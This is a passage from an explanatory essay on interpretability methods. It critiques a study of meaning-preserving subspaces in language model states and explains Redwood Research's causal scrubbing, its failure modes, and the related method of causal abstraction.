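where the top line is the average squared movement along v for edits that change the meaning and the bottom line is the same for edits that preserve it.

For example, suppose rewording moves the state by 3 units along one axis and 0.1 along another, while changing the meaning moves it by 3 along the first and 1 along the second. The squared movement from changing the meaning, divided by the squared movement from rewording, is 9/9 = 1 for the first axis and 1/0.01 = 100 for the second. The second axis is the better guide to meaning, even though the state moves less along it. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions with the most movement, would pick the first axis.

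Each subspace comes from only ten edits that preserve meaning and ten that change it, while most of the models have states of 4,096 numbers. In a state that size, ten paraphrases leave at least 4,086 independent directions along which none of them shifts it. The method adds a small constant to the ratio's denominator to avoid dividing by zero there. Almost any ten other sentences will shift the state partly in those directions, so the method would probably find high ratios even with randomly assigned labels. The useful evidence therefore comes from the other ten edits of each kind, which Dasgupta and colleagues kept for testing.

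Ten changing edits also produce at most ten independent directions with a ratio above zero. The main experiments use 32 directions per subspace, so the contrast does not determine at least 22 of them. This may be why subspaces of 1, 10 and 32 directions gave similar results.

### Swapping part of the state

To test whether the model uses these directions, Dasgupta and colleagues replace the part of the anchor's state that lies in the subspace with the same part of another sentence's state. They let the model continue from there and measure how much its next-token probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also swap the rest of the state and leave the subspace alone. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

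| Part swapped | From a paraphrase | From a sentence with a changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Rest of the state | 0.138 | 0.114 |

The other eight models showed the same pattern. The 0.040 result shows that the subspace stays nearly fixed for paraphrases not used to choose it. It is little evidence of how the model uses the subspace, since swapping in nearly identical numbers can't change the output much. The 0.360 result is the evidence of use, because putting new contents in the same directions changed the output a lot.

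The bottom row shows that the rest of the state also affects the output. Even replacing it with the same part of a paraphrase's state changed the output by 0.138, so the model's predictions still depend on wording.

Evidence about where in the model this happens is mixed. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the ratios grow with depth and that separation is strongest in the middle and later layers, but they illustrate this with only one anchor in one model. Another of their tests doesn't single out the later layers. The share of the difference between two groups of sentences that lies outside the subspace was below 1.4% at every layer of five models, compared with roughly 26–73% for PCA at every layer after the embeddings. Swapping the subspace of a sentence with a changed meaning had more effect in later layers, but so did swapping the rest of the state, whether or not the meaning had changed.

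### Where the labels come from

All of these results depend on the labels "preserving" and "changing". The dataset has 1,400 anchors, each with 20 preserving and 20 changing edits. The paper describes the dataset as synthetically constructed, but doesn't say who or what wrote the sentences, or report that people or an entailment model checked the labels.

Some labels are debatable. One anchor prompt asks for the "cognitive benefits" of regular meditation. A version that asks about its "mental effects" is labeled as preserving the meaning, while one that asks about its "psychological benefits" is labeled as changing it. Many people would say the second is closer to the original, since an effect need not be a benefit. If such cases are common, the subspace partly reflects the habits of whoever wrote the edits.

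Many of the pairs are also easy to tell apart. Half of the edits that change the meaning move to another topic or domain, such as South American rivers, so a subspace that encoded only the topic could separate them from paraphrases. The smaller edits are a better test, and reporting their results separately would help.

### Identifying a model from its subspaces

Dasgupta and colleagues also used the subspaces to identify models. They built a signature for each model by combining the parts of its state that lie in the subspaces at several layers, then matched a test model to the reference model with the most similar signature. This method identified the correct model 95.5% of the time on average over four models, compared with 86.1% when they used PCA to choose the directions. Accuracy was 94.2% after further training and 92.3% for smaller models trained to imitate the originals.

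The last figure is hard to interpret. Five of the nine models in the main set share a smaller model, Phi-3-Mini, as their imitator, and an imitator's states can differ in size from the original's. The paper doesn't explain how it compares signatures of different lengths.

Recognising a model doesn't show that its subspace encodes meaning. Two separately trained models can group prompts in exactly the same way using entirely different numbers. The result mainly shows that a subspace found in one model can't be used to test meaning in another.

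### Causal scrubbing

A researcher may have a more specific hypothesis, such as that one attention head only checks whether two counts are equal. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests such hypotheses. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a simple diagram of the calculation and matches each step to a component of the model. Two inputs belong to the same class for a component if the corresponding step gives them the same value. If the hypothesis is right, swapping the component's activations between inputs in the same class should not affect the model's performance.

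Suppose a model receives a whole number from 1 to 8 and outputs "yes" if it is above 4 and "no" otherwise. All its information about the number passes through one component, and a researcher thinks this component records only whether the number is above 4. This hypothesis puts 1 to 4 in one class and 5 to 8 in another. When the model runs on 7, the researcher can replace the component's activation with the one for 5, and the model still outputs "yes". If the hypothesis is right, every swap within a class leaves the output unchanged, so accuracy stays at 100%.

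Now suppose the researcher thinks the component records whether the number is odd. The activation for 7 can then come from 1, 3, 5 or 7. Two of these make the model answer "no". The same happens with the other numbers, so accuracy falls to 50% and the hypothesis fails.

Real hypotheses involve several components. In Redwood Research's own example, the input includes three numbers. Component A is supposed to check whether the first is above 3, B whether the second is above 3, and D whether either check succeeded. A fourth component, C, is supposed to be irrelevant. The procedure works backwards from the output:

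1. Choose a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7).
2. For D, choose a random input with the same value for "either check succeeded", say (8, 0, 4). This becomes the reference for everything that feeds into D.
3. For A, choose a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, choose one that agrees on whether the second number is above 3, such as (1, 3, 6).
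4. For anything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, including C and the second and third numbers entering A, use a random input.
5. Calculate the output from these mixed activations, repeat many times and compare the average performance with the original model's.

The swaps always use activations from real inputs, because setting a component to zero or to its average could put the model in a state it never normally reaches. For example, if a component's activation is always −1 or 1, its average may be 0, and the model's response to 0 reveals little about how it normally works.

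The method measures how much a false merge in the hypothesis reduces performance. This connects a broken symmetry to a concrete failure, a link that Joshi and colleagues found missing from the symmetry account.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every false hypothesis. One reason is that errors can cancel in the average. Suppose we score the number model on whether a number is even, a task it never learned. It still answers "yes" for numbers above 4, so it is right for 1, 3, 6 and 8, which is 50%. If we swap activations among the odd numbers and among the even numbers, half of its answers change on average, but it is still right 50% of the time, so the false hypothesis about odd numbers passes.

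Components can also cancel each other out. Suppose B adds some amount to the output and C subtracts the same amount. A hypothesis that both are irrelevant will pass, because the procedure gives the same random input to all the supposedly irrelevant components that feed into one step, so B and C still cancel. If a researcher later changes only B, the output will change.

A hypothesis can also pass because it allows hardly any swaps. If it puts every number from 1 to 8 in its own class, the procedure replaces each activation with itself, and performance can't fall. Causal scrubbing therefore penalises a hypothesis for wrongly merging classes but not for wrongly splitting them. If the model ignores a component, any hypothesis about what that component represents will also pass, because swapping its activations has no effect.

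Researchers often report results as the percentage of loss recovered. Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are, and the scale runs from 0% for predictions matched with the wrong inputs to 100% for the original model. If these two losses are 1.2 and 0.2, a swapped model with a loss of 0.4 recovers 80%. The undated web page *interpretability science* objects that a single number like this is hard to interpret and can hide cancellation, and it recommends comparing the measure with a reference and looking at its whole distribution. Comparing the outputs before and after swapping for each input would catch the cancellation in the number example, but the hypothesis would then have to explain every quirk of the model, including random ones.

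A related method, causal abstraction, also swaps activations between classes. In the number example, putting the activation for 2 into a run on 7 should change the answer from "yes" to "no". If the model doesn't use the component being tested, the answer won't change, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, generalise the theory behind the method and propose it as a foundation for interpretability. But researchers still need a good hypothesis to start from, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong ones can miss real causal structure.

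### From exact classes to meaning

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small model that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to one hypothesis, two of its attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early. "(())" and "())(" would then belong to the same class for the first two heads, and only the third would separate them. A program can sort every string into these classes without error.

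Questions about medicines have no such rule. Suppose a researcher thinks that one component records which fact about paracetamol a question asks for, and uses a language model as a judge to sort the questions into classes. If the judge puts the "at once" question in the same class as the "in a day" question, some swaps will make the model being tested answer 1,000 mg when it should answer 4,000 mg, and a true hypothesis may fail. If the judge instead gives questions about acetaminophen their own class, the procedure will never swap them with questions about paracetamol, so a model that treats the two names as different drugs could pass.
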